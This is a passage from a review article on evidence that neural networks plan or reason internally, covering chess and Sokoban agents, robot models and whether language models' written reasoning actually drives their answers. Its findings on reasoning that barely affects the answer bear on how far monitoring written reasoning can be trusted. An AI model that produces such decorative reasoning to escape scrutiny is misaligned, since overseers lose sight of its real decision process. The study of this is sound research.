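The probe shows that an internal state carries the information, which is the first condition of the working test. The patching and the blocked weights show that the output depends on that state, which is the second. The evidence is less direct for the third condition, that changing the state changes the output in the way a different future move would. Jenner and colleagues made the right first move less likely, but they did not insert a different third move and check whether Leela switched to the first move that prepares it.

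### Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their result. They do not have an exact account of the algorithm Leela uses. They chose unusually difficult boards and do not claim that Leela looks ahead on every board. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. They tested only a single line of play, so they cannot say whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

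Cruz extended the work on the same network in two directions, the first being longer lines of play. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz describes this as information "up to seven moves ahead", but the count includes the present move and the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. That move appears to be near the limit of what the network can represent.

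The effect of a future move depended on the type of exchange. It was strong when the opponent's preceding move landed on the same square as the player's last move, and weak when the future move itself landed where the opponent had just moved. This pattern held for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. It suggests that the network applies a similar procedure at each step, although some types of puzzle did not fit.

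Cruz's probes also predicted the opponent's future moves with high accuracy, even though patching the squares where those moves land had no significant direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time does not reveal, or it may hardly use the information.

Second, Cruz studied alternative lines, using puzzles in which Leela divided its probability fairly evenly between two first moves, each followed by a nearly forced continuation to different squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

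Making one future worse shifted Leela's choice towards the alternative, instead of just lowering its confidence. This is what we would expect if the network weighs the consequences of both moves, and it comes closer to the third condition of the working test. But the effects were smaller than in the main experiments, and each group that Cruz plotted contained only 36 to 111 puzzles. Comparing two lines that the network already favours is also much more limited than searching through many.

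### Look-ahead or patterns that span several moves

Leela might instead have learned patterns that cover more than one move. One such pattern could consist of a knight that can reach g6, a pawn that has to capture it and a rook with a clear path to h4. To recognise this pattern, the network would have to combine information about h4 with information about g6. Patching h4 or blocking its connection to g6 would then lower the probability of the knight move, as Jenner and colleagues observed. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

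The two accounts may differ less than they seem. If the network represents the rook move and uses it to choose the knight move, it looks ahead in the sense used here, even if it learned the combination from many similar examples. It is still unclear how general the procedure is. A general method should still work on boards unlike any in the training data, where stored patterns should fail more often. Cruz suggests testing the network on unfamiliar boards or on chess with slightly different rules.

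In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed the computation of BT4, a newer Leela network, in more detail. They trained simpler components to imitate its layers, which let them split its activations into features, such as "this square holds one of my pawns", and change one feature at a time.

In the main example, White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives a slightly higher probability to a pawn capture on g7. White's pawn on g2 is not involved in the checkmate, yet removing it makes the network choose the mate. Suppressing the feature that detects this pawn has almost the same effect, as the probabilities in the table show.

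| Move | Original board | Pawn on g2 removed | Pawn feature on g2 suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on h7 (checkmate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn captures on g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen captures on d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The close agreement confirms what the feature represents but reveals little about what later layers do with it. The feature is in the first layer, where suppressing it is nearly the same as hiding the pawn from the rest of the network. Lin and colleagues use further interventions to trace the preference to an exaggerated concern with defence, but these interventions have smaller effects and the steps are more tentative.

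Lin and colleagues also changed how the network represented a relation between pieces. One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and in this puzzle it is active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied it to h7, the probability of the queen capture fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. If the rook really defended h7, the capture would no longer be checkmate, so a real change on the board should also lower its probability.

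They also tested a connection that an attention map might suggest. The queen is safe on h7 only because a bishop on d3 protects it. Blocking three attention features from copying information from d3 to h7 lowered the probability of the checkmate only to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. This reverses the features instead of removing them, so it shows that they can affect the move but exaggerates how much the network depends on them.

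Across many boards, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most affected the network's top move with the 100 that most affected its second choice. On average, only 7% of the combined features appeared in both sets. This agrees with Cruz's finding that the network partly separates its processing of alternative moves, but it does not show that either computation extends several moves ahead.

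### Puzzles solved inside the network and answered wrongly

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network's failures. To find which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer, they used a technique called the logit lens, setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and sending the result through the network's move-scoring step. The moves from later layers were better. In a tournament, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-last and 2268 for the full network.

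On many puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' difficulty filters, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network, after the right first move, gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. Almost half ended in checkmate.

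A middle layer might produce the right move by luck, since each puzzle passes through more than a dozen layers and any of them could do so. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Removing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6%, it did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

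The look-ahead mechanism appears to work in these puzzles as a group, with somewhat smaller effects, though luck may still explain some individual cases. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the second-last layer still favoured the right move. Removing the single weight took that move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, the preference did not depend on that weight alone.

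A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that the network missed the checkmate. Confirming by intervention that the look-ahead mechanism was active also doesn't establish that the network would play the winning move, because it computed that move but played another.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ahead after the last attention layer and lost its lead in the final feed-forward layer. That layer processes each square separately and has no attention weights, so an attention map would not show where the answer changed in these puzzles.

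### Steering against safe play

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the discarded move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which would be sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles.

To measure such preferences, they used scores for king safety, threats and similar concepts from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine. For a concept c, they calculated how much a layer's choice of moves would change the score on average:

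preference for c = sum over moves m of π(m) · (c after m − c before m)

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then used boards from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that most changes this preference. At layer 13, just before the final layer, they pushed the activations along this direction so that the network put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It solved far fewer when they used random directions.

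This is good evidence that a preference related to safety affects the outcome, but the recovery rate probably overstates how often the network had computed the answer and discarded it. The winning move is a check in 76.9% of these puzzles and a capture in 77.9%, so almost any push towards aggressive play should help. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover discarded answers. It gained 519 puzzles in total and lost 129 that the network had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues do not claim to know how the network implements the preference, and they tested its causal role in only one network.

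Training might also have favoured the preference, since Leela learns to imitate search results rather than to solve puzzles. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. It devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so training on these boards would have favoured the solution. They conclude that the network most likely never encountered such boards in training and applied a preference that works well on other boards. The final layer makes the full engine's search more efficient on puzzles the network solves. On forgotten puzzles, however, the engine needs more search to find the right move with the final layer's suggestions than with the second-last layer's.

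## What is known about other trained agents and robots?

The chess experiments weakened Leela's preferred line of play, but did not insert a different line to see whether the network would follow it. Researchers have run that test on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets inside a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

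### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with no attention layers, so evidence about its reasoning has to come from behaviour, probes and interventions. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The network updates these memories three times before each move, combining each square's memory with those of its neighbours.

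The agent has no explicit model of the game in which to try out moves, but its behaviour suggests planning. For example, Guez and colleagues found that it solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move. Complex heuristics might also produce this behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in the agent's memory.

Two linear probes were trained to predict the agent's future moves from its memory. For each square, one predicts whether the agent will step onto it later in the level and from which direction, and the other predicts whether the agent will push a box off it and which way. The correct labels came from the agent's later moves. Each probe has only 160 parameters and uses the memory of a single square, so it could hardly work out a route by itself. Both probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that used the board instead of the memory.

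When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though some have gaps. In examples that Bush and colleagues show, several paths grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Sometimes a short route appears first, and a longer one replaces it when the short one proves impossible.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They tried to redirect it by adding a probe's vector w for some prediction to the memory g of a square:

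g' = g + w

The researchers intervened in 200 levels where the agent had to walk either a short route or a long one, and in 200 where it had to push a box along either a short route or a long one. On the short route, they added the vector for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar length.

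| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often in the walking levels, though their success varied greatly between sets. These levels offer only two routes, so disturbing one may be enough to make the agent take the other. The contrast is clearest in the box levels in layer 3.

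The vector for "never" is also ambiguous. The agent never steps onto a wall, so this vector may partly represent a wall. If so, the agent might have been avoiding an apparent obstacle instead of following an edited plan. A better test would change the direction of a single step.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did this with an agent of the same design, on levels too hard to solve greedily. They changed the memory h of a square by the smallest amount that raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a level α:

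h' = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for that direction. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero and checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly. The table compares these results with how well each probe predicted the future.

| What the probe reads | F1 score of the probe | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
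| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box probe could predict pushes about 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing the representation it read often changed the push. The agent tended not to follow edits that would have left a box stuck against a wall. The best-case figure allows for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, which makes it a generous measure.

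The agent's memory also contains information about which box comes next, but editing that information hardly changed what the agent did. Either the agent does not use this information in the form that the probe reads, or it also stores the information elsewhere.

The two studies seem to disagree about the agent's own direction. Editing it worked in over 90% of Bush and colleagues' levels but in only 7.1% of Taufeeque and colleagues' cases. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Bush and colleagues edited every square of a short route at every step, in simple levels with an obvious alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square in a difficult level, and suspect that the memories of the other squares still contradicted the edit. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

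The evidence about boxes meets all three conditions of the working test for "the agent reasons about X". It meets the third because changing a planned push often makes the agent's actual push change to match.

### What extra thinking time does

Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 additional updates. On average, the probes' predictions matched the agent's later moves better after each update, so the agent was still developing its plan while it waited. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved 4.7% more levels when it had six extra steps to think, and the benefit was larger in levels with long solutions. In levels where placing the first box too soon could block the rest, the agent without extra time pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early.

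The agent also learned to delay while it plans. At the start of some levels it walks in circles, and its decoded plan changes 60% faster while it circles than at other times. When the researchers trained an agent with a small bonus for standing still, it spent more of the steps in these cycles waiting, but the total number of steps in cycles stayed the same. Someone watching only the moves would probably mistake the circling for indecision.

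It is less clear whether the agent searches, meaning that it generates several plans, estimates how good each one is and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues think its planning resembles a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a plan's value and no sign that the agent holds competing plans at the same time. Thinking time also didn't help more on levels where a standard search algorithm has to examine more positions. They have low confidence in this negative result, because the agent may search in a way that their tests would miss. The evidence that a plan guides the agent's moves is much stronger than the evidence about how the agent produces it.

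### Attention maps as proof of reasoning in a driving model

Many robots and driving systems now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce actions. These models usually contain transformers, so their attention maps are available. Researchers still present these maps as proof of reasoning.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, trained such a model to drive. In one task, it navigates an underground car park using signs and floor markings. Some versions of the model write out their reasoning before choosing a turn, and others give only the turn. The researchers compared attention heat maps from both kinds and found attention concentrated on the same signs and objects. They call this "strong evidence" that the model reasons internally even when it doesn't write its reasoning out.

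The maps show that, in these examples, both versions mix in a good deal of information from the same parts of the image. They do not show what information the model copied from a sign, whether the turn depended on it, or what computation connected the two. A model that had only learned to turn right whenever it sees a right-pointing exit arrow would also need to attend to the arrow. The observation is about equally likely whether the model reasons silently or relies on a simple association, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

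The paper's claims are more cautious elsewhere. According to its introduction, computation without written text should not count as evidence of any particular form of latent reasoning (reasoning in hidden states). An appendix notes that a high attention weight does not necessarily mean the model uses the information.

Its measurements support this warning. Lin and colleagues calculated how much attention the model gave, when choosing an action, to the text it had already written. They then replaced the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length and measured how far the log probability of the correct action fell. The table gives both figures for models that wrote their reasoning before the action. In mixed training, half of the examples put the action first.

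| Task and training | Attention to written text | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a turn, reasoning always first | 47.5% | 1.81 |
| Choosing a turn, mixed training | 45.5% | 0.31 |
| Planning a path, reasoning always first | 46.9% | 0.09 |
| Planning a path, mixed training | 44.6% | 0.00 |

The attention was nearly the same in all four cases, but the effect of removing the reasoning ranged from large to none. The two tasks have different kinds of output, so comparisons between them are rough. But even within the first task, removing the reasoning had effects of 1.81 and 0.31 despite almost equal attention.

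Lin and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a fixed text that always recommended a right turn. The model's F1 score for choosing turns fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they kept the model's own description of the scene and reversed only words such as "left" and "right" in the decision, the score fell to 16.80%. This is good evidence that the text controls the turn when the model writes it before choosing a turn. The researchers also conclude that the model follows the reasoning instead of copying direction words, but the results don't establish this. The altered text still ended with an explicit decision to turn the wrong way, and a model that only copied that decision would fail in the same way.

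These interventions don't test what happens inside a model that writes no reasoning. The best evidence about such a model comes from its behaviour. A model trained to choose the turn first and explain it afterwards scored 74.50%, compared with 73.49% for one trained without any written reasoning. Both can evidently work out most turns without writing anything first. To find out whether they do more than associate signs with turns, researchers could edit the activations that represent a sign's content and check whether the turn changes accordingly, including in scenes where the model has to combine several signs.

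### Similar maps after a change to the hidden states

*STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which changing what a model computes from an image hardly changed its attention maps. This counts against treating similar maps as strong evidence of similar reasoning.

They worked with π0.5, a model that controls robot arms. To measure how strongly its hidden states depend on the object it has to handle, they painted over that object with the image's average colour and calculated

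object awareness = ‖h_masked − h_original‖ / ‖h_original‖

where h is the hidden state from which the model produces its actions. This measure rose through the early and middle layers and fell in the late ones. The researchers therefore changed the last third of the layers. Instead of its own update alone, each of these layers now adds a running average of its update and those of earlier layers, so information about the object should persist for longer.

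In layer 18, object awareness rose from 0.056 to 0.087. The attention maps from layers 13, 16 and 18 looked much the same as before, and the share of attention on the object stayed close to its original value in every layer. The method does not edit the attention weights directly, but they could still have changed because later layers compute them from the altered hidden states.

Zhao and colleagues also painted over scattered pixels and a patch of background of about the same area, to check that the model had not just become more sensitive to any damage to the image. Their ratios imply that the response to these controls rose too, from about 0.031 to 0.044, an increase of roughly 40% compared with 55% for the object. So the intervention made the hidden states more sensitive to the image in general, and only somewhat more selective for the object.

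The effect on the robot's performance was modest. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks, π0.5's average success rate rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Nearly all the gain came from one of the five groups of tasks, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. Success fell slightly in three other groups. A real robot put a pear in a bowl in 19 of 40 attempts, up from 17, a difference that could easily be chance. In a different simulator, two other models gained 5.3 and 5.7 percentage points.

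The model's hidden states changed measurably while its attention maps stayed almost the same, so similar maps are weak evidence that two models, or two versions of one model, use their inputs in the same way. This holds whether or not the method is useful.

### Blocking and swapping information at chosen depths

*EWAM* (2026) treats a striking attention pattern more carefully. The paper presents a robot model with three connected streams of 30 layers each. One processes the instruction and the current image, another predicts future video frames, and the third produces the robot's actions. The action stream can attend to all three, but the other two can't attend to it or to each other.

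The researchers measured where the action stream's attention went in 50 simulated tasks. In layers 0 to 9, 75.4% of it went to the instruction and current image. In the middle layers, attention moved from the current image towards the predicted frames, and in layers 20 to 29, 59.5% stayed within the action stream. The researchers favour the account that the robot first understands the task, then imagines the future and finally decides how to move, but they describe the attention profile as observational and test the account with interventions.

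They took a trained model with a 92.8% success rate and blocked the action stream from reading the video stream, one third of the layers at a time. Each test covered 5,000 attempts. The video stream includes the current frame and the predicted frames.

| Layers | Share of attention on the video stream | Success rate after blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 14.1% | 91.98% |
| 10–19 | 24.3% | 0.25% |
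| 20–29 | 15.3% | 65.82% |

The video stream received about the same share of attention in the first and last thirds of the layers, but blocking it reduced performance by 0.82 percentage points in the first third and 26.98 in the last. The instruction and current image received three quarters of the attention in the early layers, yet blocking them there reduced performance by only 16.27 points. The attention shares correctly indicated that video matters most in the middle layers, but they were a poor guide to how much blocking an input would reduce performance.

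In the middle layers, blocking only the predicted frames reduced success to 3.55%, while blocking only the current frame left it at 81.40%. The trained model therefore depends on its predictions, but a model can learn the task without this dependence. In a separate experiment without pretraining, a model that never had access to video in the middle layers succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 83% for the full model.

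Blocking might also cause failure because the model has never run without this information. To test whether the content matters, the researchers recorded the predicted-frame features from one successful attempt at a task and inserted them into the middle layels during five other attempts at the same task. They repeated this for five tasks, swapping the features only the first three times the model computed its actions. All 25 attempts succeeded without the swap, but only four succeeded with it.

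A failure alone could still mean that the foreign features disrupted the model. In the most informative task, the robot must pick up a bottle with its right arm if the opening faces left, and with its left arm if the opening faces right. The recorded attempt used the right arm. After the swap, the robot began with its right arm in all five attempts. In the two where this was correct, it first reached for the wrong place, then found the bottle once the swap ended. It failed in the other three.

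This suggests that the predicted frames influence which arm the robot uses and where it reaches. But every swap in this task used features from a right-handed attempt, so a disrupted model that defaults to its right arm would also use that arm. Inserting features from a left-handed attempt would distinguish between the two explanations.

The model seems to predict a future and then find movements that fit it. Its video stream can't read the action stream, so the predictions do not depend on the action under consideration. Even if the researchers are right about the predictions, this is not quite the look-ahead studied in chess, which compares the consequences of several possible moves.

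### Separate beliefs about two interacting agents

In all of these cases, researchers had to guess which variables the network might use. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Beliefs in Feedback* by training transformers on artificial data for which they could calculate the ideal internal state.

Two simple agents generated the data. Each has a hidden state, receives the other's last action as input, and responds according to fixed probabilities. The transformer receives only the sequence of actions and learns to predict the next one. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each possible hidden state of each agent and update these beliefs after every action.

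Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the observer can store these beliefs separately without losing anything, provided that they start out independent. This saves a lot of space. Let R and S be the numbers of hidden states of the two agents, and X the number of actions available to the second. The observer also has to remember the second agent's latest action, so the numbers of values it must store are

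joint belief: R·S·X − 1

separate beliefs: (R − 1) + (S·X − 1)

If all three numbers are 3, a joint belief needs 26 values and separate beliefs need only 10.

The trained transformers used the economical form. Linear probes on the residual stream explained at least 99.2% of the variation in the belief about each agent (R² ≥ 0.992). The two beliefs occupied separate parts of the stream.

To test whether the model uses its beliefs about the agents, the researchers replaced its belief about one agent with the belief it would have had after a different sequence of actions, and left the rest unchanged. They then compared the model's prediction with the ideal prediction for the new combination of beliefs. On a scale where 0% means the replacement had no effect and 100% means the edited model matched the ideal as closely as the unedited model normally does, the result was about 98%. Mixing the old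 and new beliefs in different proportions gave intermediate predictions.

This is unusually direct evidence for the third condition of the working test, because the theory specifies how far and in which direction the prediction should move. But the method did not work for every pair of agents. The separation also depends on what the model can observe. When the researchers hid one agent's actions, the ideal beliefs became entangled, and the models needed more dimensions to represent them.

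The "agents" here are small probabilistic machines without goals. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any sequence of paired symbols can be described as the interaction of two such machines. Finding two separate beliefs in a network therefore does not show that it represents its data as the work of two agents in any richer sense. The transformers were also small, and the experiment relied on knowing the correct beliefs in advance. Researchers studying a large language model or a robot rarely know them, so they would first have to discover which beliefs to look for.

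## What is known about language models that reason in text?

A language model that writes out its reasoning stores some of its intermediate results as text. Researchers who don't know which internal variables to look for can start with this text, deleting or replacing sentences to see whether the answer changes. The model can use earlier text only through its attention heads. If these heads put much of their weight on the reasoning when the model answers, that suggests the answer relies on the reasoning but doesn't prove it.

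The driving model's attention to the written reasoning was nearly the same whether removing the reasoning had a large effect or none, which is one reason to doubt attention as evidence. Attention sinks within the text may also take up much of the attention weight. Several studies have therefore compared attention to reasoning with the effects of changing the reasoning.

### Real and shuffled reasoning

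*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared a model's attention to its own reasoning with its attention to the same sentences in random order. Shuffling should change the attention if it depends on what the sentences say and how they follow from one another, but should make little difference if the heads simply attend to that stretch of text.

They tested three open-weight models on five tasks, with 50 examples of each. They measured the attention from the final answer to the reasoning in every layer and calculated

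gap = (drop in attention with real reasoning) − (drop in attention with shuffled reasoning)

The drop seems to be a decline across layers, but they don't define it precisely, so the sizes of the gaps are hard to interpret. The table shows two of the tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Task | Drop, real | Drop, shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Arithmetic problems | 23 | 23 | 0 |
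| Qwen3-0.6B | Film reviews | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic problems | 26 | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Film reviews | 32 | 21 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Arithmetic problems | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Film reviews | 26 | 7 | 19 |

Basu and Chakraborty say that a model engages with the content of its reasoning if the gap is at least 7 points, and that its attention is merely positional if the gap is smaller. They justify this threshold by citing a natural break in the results, but the 15 gaps include 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8, so it's hard to see one.

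They also ran a behavioural test, removing one reasoning sentence at a time and asking the model for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, they report a necessity of 55% on the arithmetic problems, where its gap was zero. That figure may not be this model's own, because their main table gives 55% as the average of six other small models.

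If the figure is roughly right, a model can depend on its reasoning even when shuffling leaves its total attention unchanged. The measure sums the weights over the entire text, so a head that attends to the latest subtotal could do so wherever the shuffling had put it, and the total would stay the same. A gap of zero is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the content.

The opposite inference also fails, because attention that responds to content shows that the model processes it, but not that the answer depends on it. The larger Qwen3-8B's attention responded to the order of the sentences, and Basu and Chakraborty conclude that it reads its reasoning even when the reasoning makes no difference to the answer. They give no separate necessity figure for this model, but the small models averaged only 8% on film reviews. The review remains in the prompt, so a model may read its own comments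 on the review and still get the answer from the review itself.

In all three models, the attention gap was larger for film reviews than for arithmetic, but necessity was lower for reviews. Necessity was 8% for reviews and 55% for arithmetic in the small models, and 40% and 91% in a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters. Using the attention gap to judge where the reasoning matters more would therefore rank these two tasks in the wrong order.

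Low necessity is ambiguous, because a model may use several sentences that make the same point. Two lines of reasoning are enough to make necessity low, if either leads to the answer by itself. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4, whose necessity on film reviews was 0.1%, mistakenly arguing that it would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning. The removal test therefore doesn't fully support their description of such reasoning as "decorative".

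### Attention, resampling and blocking compared

Removing a sentence from finished reasoning also leaves the later sentences in place, including conclusions the model drew from the removed one. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by letting the model write a new continuation, and then compared the results with two measures based on attention.

The study used a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters and ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, giving 20 pieces of reasoning that averaged 144 sentences.

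The first measure is resampling. To find out how much a sentence matters, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. In the first set, the model usually writes some other sentence at that point. The researchers kept only the runs in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and calculated

importance = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

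KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For example, if the model answers "19" in 80% of the runs with the original sentence and "20" in the rest, but gives each answer in half of the runs without it, the sentence's importance is 0.22.

With resampling, sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered more than calculations, which had seemed to matter most under the common shortcut of interrupting the model and demanding an answer. A likely reason is that once the model has settled on a plan, it will carry out much the same calculation however it words the next sentence.

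The second measure uses only attention. For each of the model's heads, the researchers averaged the weights between every pair of sentences, then measured the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences, and the researchers selected the 16 most concentrated. Heads that concentrated their attention on one half of the problems tended to do so on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The receiver heads generally attended to plans, doubts and checks, and hardly to calculations, which resembles the resampling result. Ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads did.

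The third measure is an intervention. The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each word of the later sentences. The later text stayed the same, so this estimates one sentence's direct effect on another. Resampling also includes indirect effects through the sentences in between.

The table shows how well the two attention-based measures agreed with resampling, as average rank correlations.

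| Comparison with resampling | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Blocked attention, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocked attention, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The agreement is real but weak. A rank correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations for blocked attention substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Those reasons may explain why the correlations are low, but they don't make attention a good guide to individual sentences. The attention measure is more convincing for kinds of sentence, because both it and resampling give plans and doubts more importance than calculations.

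Blocking attention did no better overall than measuring it, although blocking is an intervention. Suppose the model writes "so there are 19 digits" and repeats the number two sentences later. Blocking attention to the first mention may have little effect on the rest, because the model can read the second. But without the first mention, the model might never have written the second, an effect that resampling would detect and blocking would miss.

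### Where search agents put their attention

An agent that searches the web repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and receives results. The results soon make up most of its context, the text that the model can attend to. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how three such agents distributed their attention, using 150 searches from each. At the start of each reasoning step, 53.7% of the attention went to the agent's earlier reasoning, 25.6% to tool results, and the rest to other text such as the instructions and the question.

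Tool results accounted for over 85% of the text in similar searches, so the reasoning received more than ten times as much attention per word as the results did. Attention to results also dropped quickly with age, from about 10% for the latest results to 1.7% for the ones before them and about 0.7% per turn for older ones. Attention to reasoning rose again to about 4% for the earliest turns.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents use tool results once and then largely stop reading them, while treating their own reasoning as a lasting record. This is plausible, but the attention shares don't establish it. The researchers measured attention only from the first token of new reasoning at each step, and the agent may consult an old result several sentences later. They could also measure only a quarter of the layers, because the others use a different form of attention. And the agents'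 reasoning is largely about the tool results. If an agent copies a date from a web page into its notes and later attends only to the notes, its answer still depends on the page.

The researchers also think the renewed attention to the earliest reasoning is unlikely to be an attention sink, because they summed the weights over whole passages. But such a sum includes any sink in the passage, so it doesn't rule one out.

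Their behavioural test replaced results from before the last five turns with a placeholder and kept the reasoning. If the agents had stopped using old results, their accuracy should have stayed about the same. Instead, it changed by between −4.8 and +11.7 percentage points, depending on the model, the search engine and the set of questions. The largest gain, from 62.9% to 74.6%, came from a mid-sized Qwen model with a good search engine. The largest loss was five questions out of 103, which could be chance.

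A gain from removing the old results is evidence that they had affected the agent, perhaps by distracting it. The gain may instead have come from more searching, since a shorter context left room for it. On the main set of 830 questions, agents without the old results made 20 to 92 more tool calls per question. Some of these calls may have recovered information that the agents still needed.

Individual answers also changed more than the averages show. GPT-OSS-120B scored 79.4% with the old results and 79.5% without them, but about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably random, since the agents' word choice was partly random and a second run might have produced different answers anyway. The researchers measured attention only in three settings where removing old results helped, so they can't tell whether the agents that lost accuracy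 had attended more to those results.

The behavioural test therefore shows whether to keep old results, and the answer varies between agents. The attention shares suggest why removing old results often does little harm, but someone relying on the shares alone would not have expected the gains, the losses or the additional searches.

A small experiment by Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, also separates attention from influence. They gave an agent, Qwen3.5-4B, a tool that always failed. After several attempts, they sent the agent a message and recorded how strongly it attended to the message and whether it gave up on the tool. One message told the agent in ordinary language that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop. Another contained the same words in random order.

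The scrambled message received more attention than the readable one, 0.55 compared with 0.43. But the agent gave up in 8% of tasks with the scrambled message, the same as with no message, and in 36% with the readable one. Santana and Vico suggest that unusual text attracts attention. The finding is preliminary because they measured attention in only one layer of one small model, on 36 tasks, but using the same words in both messages is a good control. The result shows that a message can receive more attention without having more effect on what the agent does.

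### Decodable beliefs and the choice of action

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether information that an agent demonstrably has also determines what it does. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a small grid. Before every move, it saw the complete grid, then reasoned in text and chose one of four directions.

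The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from the model's activations. Before the model reasoned, the probes were right about the key and the door every time and placed the agent within one cell of its true position in 95.5% of cases. They also fitted a model of how much the agent values each position, based on its choices. From these they calculated

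belief–action gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action)

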